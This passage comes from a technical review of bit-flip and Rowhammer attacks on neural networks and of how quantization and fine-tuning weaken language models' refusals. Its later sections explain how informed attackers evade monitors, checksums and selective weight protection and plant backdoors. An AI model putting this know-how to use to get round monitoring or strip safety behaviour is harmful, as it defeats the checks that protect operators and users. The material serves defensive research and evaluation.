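| ResNet-50 | 98.1 | 20 | 75.3 | 5.2 | 72.5 |
| ViT-B | 93.0 | 20 | 85.0 | 25.0 | 81.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 91.0 | 20 | 78.0 | 20.0 | 74.0 |
| BERT-Large | 74.0 | 200 | 91.0 | 1.25 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82.0 | 100 | 67.3 | 22.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.0 | 100 | 67.8 | 15.0 | 28.0 |

Rahaman and colleagues report detection accuracy of up to 98% for vision models and between 74% and 95% for language models. The 95% figure comes from a separate test on an 8-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B. Repair worked well on the vision models but recovered little of the language models' accuracy. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that errors build up through a language model's many layers and that the layer mean is too crude a replacement for the original weights.

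The repair method also handles sign flips poorly. Suppose a layer's weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight of 0.05 changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁷. That value is easy to find, and resetting it to 0 nearly restores the original. But a sign flip changes 0.4 to −0.4, and both values are four standard deviations from the mean. A filter strict enough to reset the damaged weight would also reset every healthy weight of 0.4.

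This may explain the poor recovery after an attack that flipped the signs of 100 large weights. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.1% to 29.3%, and repair raised it to only 46.9%. Another table in the paper shows repair raising accuracy from the same 29.3% to 94.1%, but that would make the repaired model more accurate than the original.

In hardware estimates, BARE-AI increased running time by an average of 10.2%, chip area by less than 4%, and energy use by less than 3%. Using only 20 counters reduced the added time to 6.3%, with 93.6% detection accuracy. The classifier needs about six clock cycles to reach a decision. These overheads don't depend on how many bits an attacker flips.

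False alarms are a more serious problem for BARE-AI than for checksums, because normal activity varies from one input to the next. The false-alarm rate was 2–3% in tests with exponent flips, 5% with sign flips and 10–15% with fraction flips. If the rate were 3% per input, detection were 98%, and an attack affected one input in 10,000, there would be about 300 false alarms for every real one. If each alarm triggered an automatic repair, BARE-AI could gradually damage a healthy model by resetting its large weights.

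The detection results may also be better than a real chip would achieve. They come from three classifiers working together in GPU software, whereas the hardware estimates are for a much smaller neural network. The loss was among the most informative measurements in the software tests, but calculating it requires the correct answers, which a device in normal use wouldn't have.

### The cost of watching only some weights

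A sensitivity map saves little effort in monitoring, since RADAR and LM-Fix can check most or all of a model with only a few kilobytes of reference data. Watching only selected weights can also miss attacks. Liu and colleagues ran progressive bit search on ResNet-20 three times with different data, and no layer had a bit flipped in all three runs. A defender who watched only the layers hit in one run might therefore miss the next attack.

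If each flip hits a watched weight with probability c, independently of the others, the chance of noticing an attack with k flips is

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

In one set of NeuroPots tests, decoys received about 72% of the flips. At that rate, ten flips would almost certainly hit at least one decoy. But accidental errors are not aimed at decoys, so if the decoys account for 0.5% of a model's weights, a single random flip will miss them 99.5% of the time.

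Watching randomly chosen weights is less effective than the formula implies. With 14 independent flips, watching 15% of the weights should detect about 90% of attacks. Liu and colleagues had to watch at least half of ResNet-20's neurons to do that well, probably because the flips in each attack cluster around a few neurons. Watching that many made the model take 2.6 times as long to run.

Even checking every weight doesn't cover attacks on the program code that runs the model, which *BitShield* addresses.

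If secure memory is limited, a defender could use a sensitivity map to choose which clean weights to store there for quick repair. The highest-ranked weights would go in secure memory and the rest on a slower disk. The defender would still check the whole model for damage.

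## Can quantization spare the weights that safety depends on?

Quantization also changes a model's weights, so a model can lose refusals without any fault or attack. In the earlier 8-bit example, with a largest weight of 1.27 and a step of 0.01, rounding moves a weight by at most 0.005. A 4-bit integer has only 16 possible values. If seven steps cover the range from zero to 1.27, each step is about 0.18, and rounding can move a weight by up to 0.09. A weight of 0.37 becomes 0.36, but one of 0.08 becomes zero.

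A bit flip changes one weight, possibly by a huge amount, while quantization changes almost every weight slightly. Quantization preserves most of a model's behaviour, but the model may answer a request it only just refused before. A developer who knew which weights refusals depend on could store those weights more precisely and round only the rest.

### Why perplexity and accuracy can miss the damage

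Most quantization methods try to keep a model's outputs on ordinary text close to the originals. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, argue that this goal leaves out safety. Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B show that judging by perplexity alone can favor a less safe model. The version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests had a perplexity of 7.23 on Wikipedia text, worse than the 6.14 of the raw model it came from. But it scored 62.6% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, compared with 50.3% for the raw model.

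Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, suggest a geometric reason. The values inside a language model can vary in thousands of independent directions, and earlier research suggests that refusal depends on only a few of them. Perplexity reflects errors in all the directions together. Let α be the average energy of the signal in the refusal directions, divided by its average energy in all directions. Then

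signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = α × overall signal-to-noise ratio

Suppose the signal is 100 times stronger than the rounding noise overall, and α is 0.01. For refusal, the signal is then only as strong as the noise. Xu and colleagues argue that an α between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain the gap they found between perplexity and refusals. They chose that range to fit their results, so the results can't count as evidence for it.

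### How Critical Weight Protection chooses weights

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, use a contrastive score to decide which weights to round. They run the model on 128 examples from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and calculate the gradient of the loss for every weight. The average squared gradient is the weight's importance for safety. They repeat this with 128 ordinary instructions to get its importance for general ability. The score is

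safety score = importance for safety − β × importance for general ability

where β is 1 in the main tests. They calculate a fairness score in a similar way, using pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and add it to the safety score. Finally, they rank the weights by the total, keep the top 60% in 16-bit floating point and store the rest as 4-bit integers. For the rounding they use AWQ, a common method that needs no retraining.

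In theory, squared gradients are well suited to estimating the harm from rounding. They approximate the curvature h in the earlier formula for harm, ½hd², where d is the change in the weight. Rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between −s/2 and s/2, where s is the step size, so the average of d² is s²/12 and the expected harm is hs²/24. All the weights in a group share the same step, so their ranking within the group depends only on h. A weight's size matters for deletion and sign flips, but it doesn't affect this ranking.

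Adding the fairness score makes it harder to tell how well the method protects safety. A weight that scores 5 for safety and −4 for fairness has a total of 1, so it ranks below a weight that scores 1 on each, even though the first matters much more for safety.

### Results in three languages

Al Hakim and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They gave each model 315 harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic, and used another model to judge whether the replies were safe. The table shows the percentage judged safe.

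| Model and language | Original, 16 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | 60% of weights kept at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma, Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama, English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen, English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
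| Qwen, Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

Ordinary quantization lowered the score in seven of the nine cases, and the protected model scored higher than the original in eight. Keeping the right weights precise should at most restore a model's original score, so it can't explain why Llama's score in Korean rose from 15.2% to 66.1%. The judge could label a reply invalid if it was nonsensical or irrelevant, so part of the gain may come from fewer invalid replies. The paper also reports the same Arabic score, 89.101%, for Llama and Qwen, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

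The researchers then compared their ranking with one based on SNIP, the version of gradient times weight described earlier. They used Llama and two sets of harmful English requests, Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful reply.

| Weights kept at 16 bits | Do-Not-Answer, their ranking | Do-Not-Answer, SNIP | HEx-PHI, their ranking | HEx-PHI, SNIP |
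|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.3 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that their ranking performs better. Their fairness results mostly support this, but at every share of weights protected, each ranking did better on one of the two safety tests. HEx-PHI, one of those tests, has only 300 requests, so the rankings' results on it differ by just three to eight requests.

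These tests also can't show whether either ranking prevents damage, because ordinary quantization didn't cause any. The original Llama gave harmful replies to 6.1% of Do-Not-Answer prompts and 9.7% of HEx-PHI prompts, while the ordinary 4-bit version did so for 6.0% and 9.0%.

### How much memory does this save?

If a share k of the weights stay at 16 bits and the rest take 4, the average number of bits per weight is

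16k + 4(1 − k) = 4 + 12k

The computer also needs a record of which format each weight uses. The simplest is a map with one extra bit per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, each figure in the table is also the model's size in gigabytes.

| Weights kept at 16 bits | Average bits per weight | With a one-bit map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | not needed |
| 20% | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 40% | 8.8 | 9.8 |
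| 60% | 11.2 | 12.2 |
| All | 16.0 | not needed |

Full 4-bit quantization cuts the model's size by 75%. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits reduces that saving to 30% and makes the model 2.8 times as large as the 4-bit version, before counting the size of the map.

Storing every weight in 8 bits would take less memory than keeping either 60% or 40% at 16 bits and the rest at 4. The two approaches use equal memory when 4 + 12k = 8, where k is the fraction kept at 16 bits. That fraction is a third, or a quarter if the map's storage is included. In the same study, two 8-bit methods stayed fairly close to the original Llama, with safe replies to 14.6% and 13.3% of the Korean requests and 30.4% and 28.3% of the Arabic ones. A developer who only wants to preserve the original behaviour could therefore use 8 bits throughout, without a sensitivity map.

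Keeping 60% of the weights is hardly selective, since a random choice of that size would include about 60% of the weights that matter most. Al Hakim and colleagues did not test a random choice, but they reversed the fairness ranking and got worse fairness than with ordinary 4-bit quantization. This suggests that the choice of weights matters for fairness, but they report no equivalent test for safety.

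Keeping 20% of the weights at 16 bits is more promising than keeping 60%. It needs an average of 6.4 bits per weight and did about as well on the two sets of harmful requests. However, Llama's SafetyBench accuracy fell to 73.8%, below the 75.9% it scored with no weights kept at 16 bits. The researchers did not report results at 20% for Korean or Arabic, where ordinary quantization had done the most harm.

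### Repairing a model after quantization

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repairs safety after quantization. It gives the same prompts to the original and quantized models, then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's replies. The training updates only the weights with the highest SNIP scores and recalculates the ranking every 1,000 steps. The updated weights stay in the same low-precision format, so the model takes up no more memory than before the repair.

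The table shows how many harmful requests succeeded against a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat after different amounts of repair.

| Share of weights updated | Harmful requests that succeeded | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | none |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Updating 60% of the weights worked almost as well as updating all of them and took a little over half the time. But the experiment doesn't show that SNIP selected the right weights, because it didn't compare them with randomly chosen ones. Qi and colleagues got most of the benefit of safety training Llama3-8B by updating only 1% of its weights. They used a different model, score and training method, but their result suggests that a repair doesn't always need to change most of the model.

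Chen and colleagues update only some of the weights, partly to avoid harming general ability, but their results don't support this reason. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, rose from 6.4 with no repair to 6.6 with 20% of the weights updated and 7.3 with all of them.

A version of Q-resafe without training works much like Critical Weight Protection. It keeps the weights with the highest SNIP scores at 16 bits and rounds the others to 4 bits. At one setting for how randomly the model chooses its words, 25.1% of harmful requests succeeded against the original Llama-2, 42.4% against the AWQ version and 25.0% against the protected one. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 10.4%, 17.9% and 11.1%. Across six such settings, both protected models were within 1.3 percentage points of their originals.

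This is better evidence for sparing weights than the tests of Critical Weight Protection, because ordinary quantization caused clear harm and the protected models returned to their original behaviour without overshooting it. But if Chen and colleagues kept their default share of 60%, the protected models would also need 11.2 bits per weight.

### Changing how the rounding works

Wee and colleagues keep every weight at 4 bits and don't rank them at all. Their method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization, rescales and rotates the weights before rounding. These changes cancel out in the full-precision model, but they affect which errors the rounding introduces. The method learns the transformation that minimizes

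loss = (distance from the safety-trained model) − 0.75 × (distance from the raw model)

The first distance covers the 500 tokens that are most likely to come next according to the safety-trained model. The second covers the 500 tokens for which the two models' predictions differ most, because the later training had the largest effect there. Leaving out the other tokens also keeps the method stable. When Wee and colleagues used the whole vocabulary and raised the factor from 0.75 to 1, perplexity rose to 69,031.

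Their tests also rounded the values that the model computes as it runs to 4 bits, which is harder than rounding the weights alone. Llama 3.1 8B's SafetyBench score fell from 62.6% to 57.5% with the best existing method and to 60.1% with theirs, so their method avoided about half of the loss. Llama-2-7B's score fell from 50.0% to 48.9% with the existing method and to 49.7% with theirs. The gain for Qwen2-7B, from 66.5% to 66.8%, is too small to mean much. Their method took 26 minutes on one GPU for Llama-2-7B, four more than the existing method. It also needs a copy of the raw model, which some developers don't release.

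SafetyBench tests whether a model can recognize safe answers, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Quantization can impair recognition much more than refusal. When Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Llama with GPTQ, another 4-bit method, its SafetyBench accuracy fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, but harmful replies on Do-Not-Answer rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%.

*Q-realign*, by Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), uses quantization to restore safety that a model lost during fine-tuning. It first trains a simple classifier for each layer of the original model to separate the internal values that harmless and harmful requests produce. It then adjusts the scaling and clipping used in quantization to keep the values for harmless requests close to what they were and push those for harmful requests towards the side of the classifier's boundary where the original model would have put them.

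After Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data in which 10% of the examples were harmful, the model gave harmful replies to 44.2% of test requests. Q-realign reduced this to 8.7% with 8-bit weights and activations, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the rate of harmful replies was 13.6%. It fell to 2.9% when both were 4-bit, but only because the model had largely stopped working. Its MMLU accuracy was 28.4%, close to guessing, and its replies were less coherent.

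### Protecting the attention cache

A language model stores intermediate values for the words it has already processed, so it doesn't have to recompute them. In a long conversation, this attention cache can take up more memory than anything else, so operators often quantize it too. Xu and colleagues left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache in eleven models. They then counted how many AdvBench requests each model had refused before the rounding but answered after it. The table shows six of the models.

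| Model | Refusals lost at 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits | Perplexity at 16 bits | Perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 10.02 | 10.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 7.73 | 7.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 5.30 | 5.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 5.22 | 5.37 |
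| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6.52 | 44,985 |

Across all eleven models, losses ranged from 0.0% to 90.3% at 4 bits and from 50.0% to 98.4% at 2 bits. No single number of bits was a reliable limit for every model.

Xu and colleagues call the damage silent, meaning that perplexity doesn't reveal it. But perplexity did reveal it in the most extreme case, Qwen-2.5-7B, where it rose almost 7,000-fold. Their main example is Mistral-7B, which lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. By these figures, the model stopped refusing about 50 requests and started refusing about 44 others, which looks more like random changes in borderline cases than a general loss of safety. Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of silent damage. At 3 bits, its refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, while its perplexity rose only from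 5.30 to 6.66.

Much of the damage occurs because channels (the positions in each list of cached values) share one scale. Suppose one channel varies between −50 and 50 and the others between −1 and 1. Four bits divide the full range into 15 steps of about 6.7, so nearly all the information in the other channels is lost. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduces the problem. On Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, this cut the share of lost refusals from 91.8% to 2.7% and used about 3% more memory.

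Separate scales barely helped Qwen-2.5-7B, which still lost 88.2% of its refusals at 4 bits. Keeping the cache for the first two of its 28 layers at 16 bits reduced the loss to 1.9% and added 7% to the cache's memory. The choice of layers mattered, because the loss was 88.9% when Xu and colleagues instead protected two layers chosen by how the model distributes its attention. Other models depend on more of the cache. Phi-3.5-mini needed 15 of its 32 layers at 16 bits, which added 47% to the memory.

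To choose between these remedies, Xu and colleagues round only the most sensitive layer, first with one shared scale and then with a separate scale for each channel, and compare how many refusals are lost. If separate scales remove most of the damage, they are usually the right remedy for the whole cache. The full procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time. It prevented 52% to 98% of the loss of refusals in the eight models with a substantial problem.

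### Does moderate quantization harm safety?

Earlier studies of how weight quantization affects safety had mixed results. Al Hakim and colleagues cite one in which moderate quantization sometimes made models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), while heavier quantization made them more vulnerable. In another, quantization made models more resistant to attack prompts developed on other models but less resistant to direct attacks. Other studies found a general loss of safety.

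Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. The 4-bit AWQ version of Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better than the original on Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI, but on the requests in three languages, its share of safe replies fell by 2.6 percentage points in English, 5.6 in Korean and 7.2 in Arabic.

Some studies also combine rounding with fine-tuning, which can weaken safety by itself. Chen and colleagues applied QLoRA, which does both, to Llama-2-7B-Chat using harmless conversations. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.3% to 42.3% at 4 bits and to 41.7% at 8 bits. Rounding errors are much smaller at 8 bits, so fine-tuning probably caused most of the damage. Using ten harmful examples instead raised the 4-bit rate to 85.3%.

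Chen and colleagues compare AWQ's 42.4% with a baseline of 0.3%, but they measured the two with different settings for how the model chooses words. At the setting that produced 42.4%, the original model's rate was already 25.1%. In a further experiment, AWQ's success rate was 10.5% at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4 and 38.6% at 2, so rounding alone seems to have weakened this model's refusals.

Finally, automatic judges can misclassify nonsense as harmful. Gemma-7B gave only invalid or irrelevant replies after quantization with SmoothQuant, yet its measured harmful-reply rate was 100% on two of the tests. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed this and left this pairing of model and method out of their later analysis.

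### Rounding errors and bit flips

Keeping a weight at 16 bits reduces its rounding error but doesn't help the computer repair a flipped bit, because none of the extra bits are check bits. None of the five papers on quantization and safety reports a test with bit flips, so their results don't show that any of these methods would protect refusals from faults or attacks.

Comparisons of number formats give some reason for caution. Abumandour and colleagues found that single bit flips did far more damage in the numbers an image classifier kept at high precision than in its quantized weights. They did not choose those numbers for their importance to safety, so we can't infer from this result how a language model with Critical Weight Protection would behave. The choice between 16-bit formats may also matter, since *Not All Errors Are Equal* found bfloat16 more vulnerable than float16 to faults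 in computed values.

The two kinds of protection also compete for memory. Storing three copies of every 4-bit weight takes 12 bits per weight. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, with a map recording which are which, takes slightly more, at 12.2 bits per weight. A majority vote among the three copies could repair scattered bit flips anywhere in the model, but it couldn't correct rounding errors, because every copy would contain the same ones.

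## What can an attacker who knows the defence still do?

Some defences work only because the attacker planned for an unprotected model. One example is weight reconstruction, which spreads the error from a flipped bit over many weights so that each is only slightly wrong. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) tested it on ResNet-32, a small image classifier. The attack planted a backdoor, which made the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contained a certain pattern. It succeeded 91% of the time on the unprotected model, and 33% on the protected model when the attacker didn't know about the defence. When the attacker planned the flips on a protected copy, the success rate rose to 94%.

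The informed attack was hardly easier to notice, since it left the model's accuracy on ordinary images at 89.5%, compared with 91.0% after the uninformed attack. The drop to 33% therefore happened because the attacker didn't know about the defence, which a defender can't count on.

### Which secrets can a defender rely on?

Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except its key, a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. A design is hard to keep secret because every copy of the system uses it. A key is a random number, so each machine can have its own, and the owner can replace a key that leaks.

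By this standard, the list of protected weights isn't a safe secret if the model is public, because an attacker can work it out too. A random key that decides which weights share a codeword is a reasonable secret if the attacker can't read it and it is too long to guess. An 8-bit key has only 256 possible values, while a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Some defences draw new random numbers while the model runs, so there is no fixed key to steal. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works but not these numbers. It also assumes that the attacker can't see the altered model or program. This is reasonable for an attacker who shares the machine without special privileges, but malicious software with full control could read both from memory.

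### Turning to other weights

An attacker's simplest response to selective protection is to skip the protected weights and flip the next most sensitive ones. In the DNN-Defender tests, this took more flips as the list of protected bits grew. But a longer list isn't always practical. The weight encoding defence checks only the most sensitive layers to save time, while Tol and colleagues' attack can use any layer. They estimate that checking all of ResNet-34 would add 834 seconds of running time and 375 megabytes of data, more than four times the size of the model.

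Further training can get around protected weights too. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) reports that freezing safety-critical weights, so that training can't change them, protects against only minor modifications. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) froze the layers that seemed responsible for refusal in six chat models, but training on 100 harmful examples still removed nearly all explicit refusals.

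Freezing did help against accidental contamination. When 5% of the examples used to train Llama-3.1-8B were harmful, the protected model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its intended task. When 15% of the examples were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14% of those requests.

These results show that a model can lose a behaviour through changes outside the part where researchers located it, though a few bit flips might not have this effect.

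### Getting past the repair

An attacker who knows the defence can try to cause more errors than the code can correct. Rahaman and colleagues note that clustered bit flips can evade simple codes or overwhelm scrubbing, the regular checking and repair of memory. With enough errors, the decoder can also change a damaged codeword into the wrong valid codeword.

Galil and colleagues argue that their attack could exploit this to reverse the signs of weights protected by DeepNcode, a defence that stores each weight as a longer codeword. The attacker wouldn't need to know the code but would have to observe the decoded weights. Galil and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this attack, so it isn't clear how many flips it would take. A secret key can make such attacks harder. Even when the attacker had the key, 650 errors in the *SANAI* tests did only about a thirtieth as much damage as they did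 without scattering.

Sometimes an attack succeeds without adaptation because the defence doesn't address the kind of error the attack causes. Weight scaling multiplies every weight by a constant c before storing it and divides by c when the model runs. If c is 10, a weight of 0.4 is stored as 4. An error that adds 1 to the stored value changes the weight by only 0.1. But a sign flip changes 4 to −4, and dividing by 10 gives −0.4, the same as without scaling. Galil and colleagues report that their sign-flip attack did as much damage with scaling as without it.

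### Changing the target at random

Aegis, a defence for image classifiers (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), makes attacks harder to plan by varying which part of the model gives the answer. It adds small classifiers to the hidden layers, so the model can answer before reaching the final layer. For each image, Aegis picks a few of these classifiers at random and uses the answer from the first one that is confident enough. Bits that an attacker has flipped in later layers then have no effect. Aegis also trains the added classifiers on the outputs of a deliberately damaged model.

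The researchers tested three attacks that make a model give wrong answers chosen by the attacker, using two models and four sets of images. Each attack could flip 50 bits. In the informed version, the attacker knew everything about the defence except the random choices and accounted for the added classifiers when planning the flips. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, over the 24 combinations of attack, model and image set.

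| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | not applicable |
| Added classifiers with fixed rules for exiting | 39 | 80 |
| Aegis | 16 | 36 |

Fixed exits lost nearly all their value once the attacker knew about them, while Aegis still prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Informed attacks succeeded less than 40% of the time in 14 of the 24 combinations, but the highest success rate was 60.8%. For one of the three attacks, the researchers also tested random exits without the extra training. The average success rate was 75% with fixed exits, 46% with random exits and 37% with the full method, so most of the improvement came from choosing exits at random.

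Another informed attack, which concentrated on the early layers, succeeded more often than the standard informed version in six of eight combinations. Its highest success rate was 51.7%. However, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 6 to 28 percentage points, so an operator would be more likely to notice it.

### Defeating the monitor

An attacker can also exploit a monitor designed for momentary errors. DeepDyve, for example, compares a model's answers with those of a smaller model. If they disagree, it runs the main model again and accepts the second answer. This works if the error is gone by the second run, but a flipped bit stays in memory until the computer reloads or repairs the weight. Tol and colleagues point out that the second run uses the same damaged weights, so DeepDyve would accept the same wrong answer.

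They also argue that an attack could evade RADAR's checksums by avoiding the top bits of the weights, though they did not test this. They estimate that extending RADAR to every bit of a ResNet-20 would increase its running time by up to 40%.

### Attacking the program code

Even if the weights are perfectly protected, an attacker can still target the program that uses them. A compiler can turn a neural network into a standalone program that contains the weights and the instructions for computing with them. *BitShield* (2025) reports flipping every bit of the instructions in 13 such programs, one at a time. On average, 2.9% of the flips reduced accuracy to random guessing. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) reports that attacks on program code needed an average of 1.4 flips, compared with 12 to 24 for earlier attacks on weights.

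An attacker can still damage a model's instructions when its weights are quantized. Each of the three quantized models in the BitShield survey had more than 11,000 code bits, any one of which could ruin the model if flipped.

An attacker can also target software libraries that many models share. Yan and colleagues examined 154,554 points where a common mathematics library chooses between two paths. Reversing the choice lowered ResNet-50's accuracy at 85 of these points and caused a crash or a timeout at 148. Their defence uses a kind of sensitivity map for code to find the vulnerable places, then inserts random dummy operations before them so that an attacker no longer knows where the important bits are.

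In the BitShield survey, the instructions took up only 43 to 333 kilobytes per program, so it is practical to check all of them instead of only the most sensitive. But the check is also part of the program, and a single bit flip that makes the program skip the comparison would defeat even a good checksum.

BitShield tries to solve this with two linked checks. Before each layer, the program compares a checksum of its own instructions with a stored value and stops if they differ. The second check measures how the model reached its answer. It calculates the gradient that would push the answer back towards a random guess, then adds up the absolute values to get a size. BitShield has already recorded this size for the training images, and it raises an alarm if the new value is outside the range from

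minimum − 0.3 × (average − minimum) to maximum + 0.3 × (maximum − average)

If the recorded sizes run from 2 to 10 with an average of 5, the permitted range is 1.1 to 11.5. This check can detect damage to the weights or the instructions if the damage changes the gradient enough.

BitShield links the two checks by using the correct checksum to scramble some of the numbers in the gradient calculation, then unscrambling them with a checksum of the current instructions. Suppose one number is 6, or 110 in binary, and the correct checksum is 5, or 101. Flipping the number's bits wherever the checksum has a 1 gives 011. Repeating this with the same checksum restores 110. But if damage to the instructions has changed the checksum to 100, the result is 111, or 7. An attacker who disables the first comparison is therefore still likely to trigger the second alarm.

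The researchers simulated informed attackers who tried to lower accuracy by at least 3% without causing a crash or an alarm. Without BitShield, every attack on code and 96% of attacks on weights succeeded. With BitShield, none of 5,000 attacks on code succeeded, but 187 of 2,500 attacks on weights (7.5%) did. The rate for weights rose to about 15% when the attacker tried hardest to avoid affecting the gradient check. BitShield increased running time by an average of 2.5%.

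The result for code depends partly on the simulated memory. In 2,346 of the 5,000 attacks, the attacker found no suitable bit to flip. The simulated memory had between 0.16 and 65 flippable cells per million, while Tol and colleagues found about 360 per million in one real chip, which could give an attacker more options. BitShield's researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still evade it by changing all the necessary bits together. They also left quantized models out of the main tests, and Yan and colleagues object that BitShield can't protect such models if their gradients can't be computed.

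### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Wang and colleagues write that Aegis is meant to make attacks harder, not to prevent them. An attacker who can flip any number of bits can replace the whole model, so no defence that protects only some of the weights can stop every attack. Even an attacker unaware of Aegis raised the success rate of one attack from about 20% to 58% by flipping 500 bits instead of 50.

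Making an attack require more bit flips can still be enough to stop it if the attacker can't physically produce that many. Tol and colleagues found that only 0.036% of the cells in a 128-megabyte region of memory could flip. They estimated a 3% chance of finding a page, a block of 4,096 bytes, in which two chosen bits could both flip, and a 0.003% chance for three.

These estimates assume 34 flippable cells per page, but the total count implies an average of about 12. With that average, the chance for two bits would be about 0.4%. On the most vulnerable chip tested, which averaged 109 flippable cells per page, the same calculation gives about 30%. How much physical limits protect a defender therefore depends heavily on the memory chip.

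Strong error correction benefits from these limits. SANAI's stronger code repairs 12 errors in a 136-bit codeword, so an attacker would need at least 13 cells that can flip in the same codeword. If 0.036% of cells can flip and they are scattered at random, a codeword contains 0.05 such cells on average. Even on the most vulnerable chip, the average would be only about 0.5. An ordinary code that repairs one error offers a much smaller margin, and the GPU attack described earlier produced hundreds of cases in which two bits flipped within the same 16-byte block.

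Physical limits on attackers can weaken as attacks improve. Tol and colleagues assumed that an attacker could flip only about one bit per page, but Wang and colleagues later repeated the attack on a real computer and flipped ten bits of a model, several of them in the same page. Regular repair would help against repeated attacks because it stops errors from building up in a codeword.

Estimates of the time needed also vary. Wang and colleagues give tens or hundreds of seconds per flip, so 50 flips could take several hours. Tol and colleagues report 0.4 seconds of memory disturbance per flip after preparation, so a defender shouldn't rely on an attack being slow.

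None of these limits apply to malicious software that can write to memory freely, so the defender also has to control access to the machine.

### What does a sound test need?

The first requirement is to search the defended model again for harmful bits. This search should also account for the defence, as the searches did in the tests of weight reconstruction and Aegis.

A defence also needs testing against several attack goals. For example, binarization restricts weights to two values, and a binarized ResNet-32 takes up only 65 pages of memory. Tol and colleagues therefore concluded that an attacker limited to one flip per page couldn't plant their backdoor. But Wang and colleagues found that a different backdoor attack needed only 50 flips in a binarized model, compared with 206 in the ordinary version. When Galil and colleagues tried only to reduce a binarized ResNet-18's accuracy, three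 sign flips removed 61% of it and ten removed 96.5%.

A test should allow the attacker to target the defence itself, including its check bits, stored copies and program code. Any part the test excludes should have a separate reason to be safe, such as storage in protected hardware.

The test also needs a stated fault budget that sets how many bits the attacker can flip, where those bits can be and how long the attack can take. It is better to increase the budget until the defence fails than to stop at one convenient number. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a range because freezing layers worked for small amounts of harmful training data but failed for larger amounts.

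They also recommend comparing each defence with a suitable control, which for selective protection could be protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights. The defended model must also remain useful. One repair in their study restored 98% of refusals but made the model refuse 66% of harmless requests.

The table compares four of the published tests.

| Defence tested | New search of the defended model? | Attacker's goal | Attack on the defence itself? | Fault budget |
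|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight reconstruction | yes | answers triggered by a pattern | no | 95 flips in the undefended baseline |
| Selective protection by Galil and colleagues | not stated | lower accuracy | no | 10 flips |
| Aegis | yes | chosen wrong answers | added classifiers only | 50 flips, up to 500 in some tests |
| BitShield | yes | lower accuracy | yes | flippable cells in simulated memory |

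These differences make it hard to rank the defences. BitShield's comparison with earlier work lists Aegis as stopping 63.8% of informed weight attacks, BitShield 92.5% and NeuroPots 100%. The Aegis figure equals the average from Aegis's own 24 tests, which used different attacks with a different goal. A fair ranking would require running the same attacks, with the same budget, against all three.

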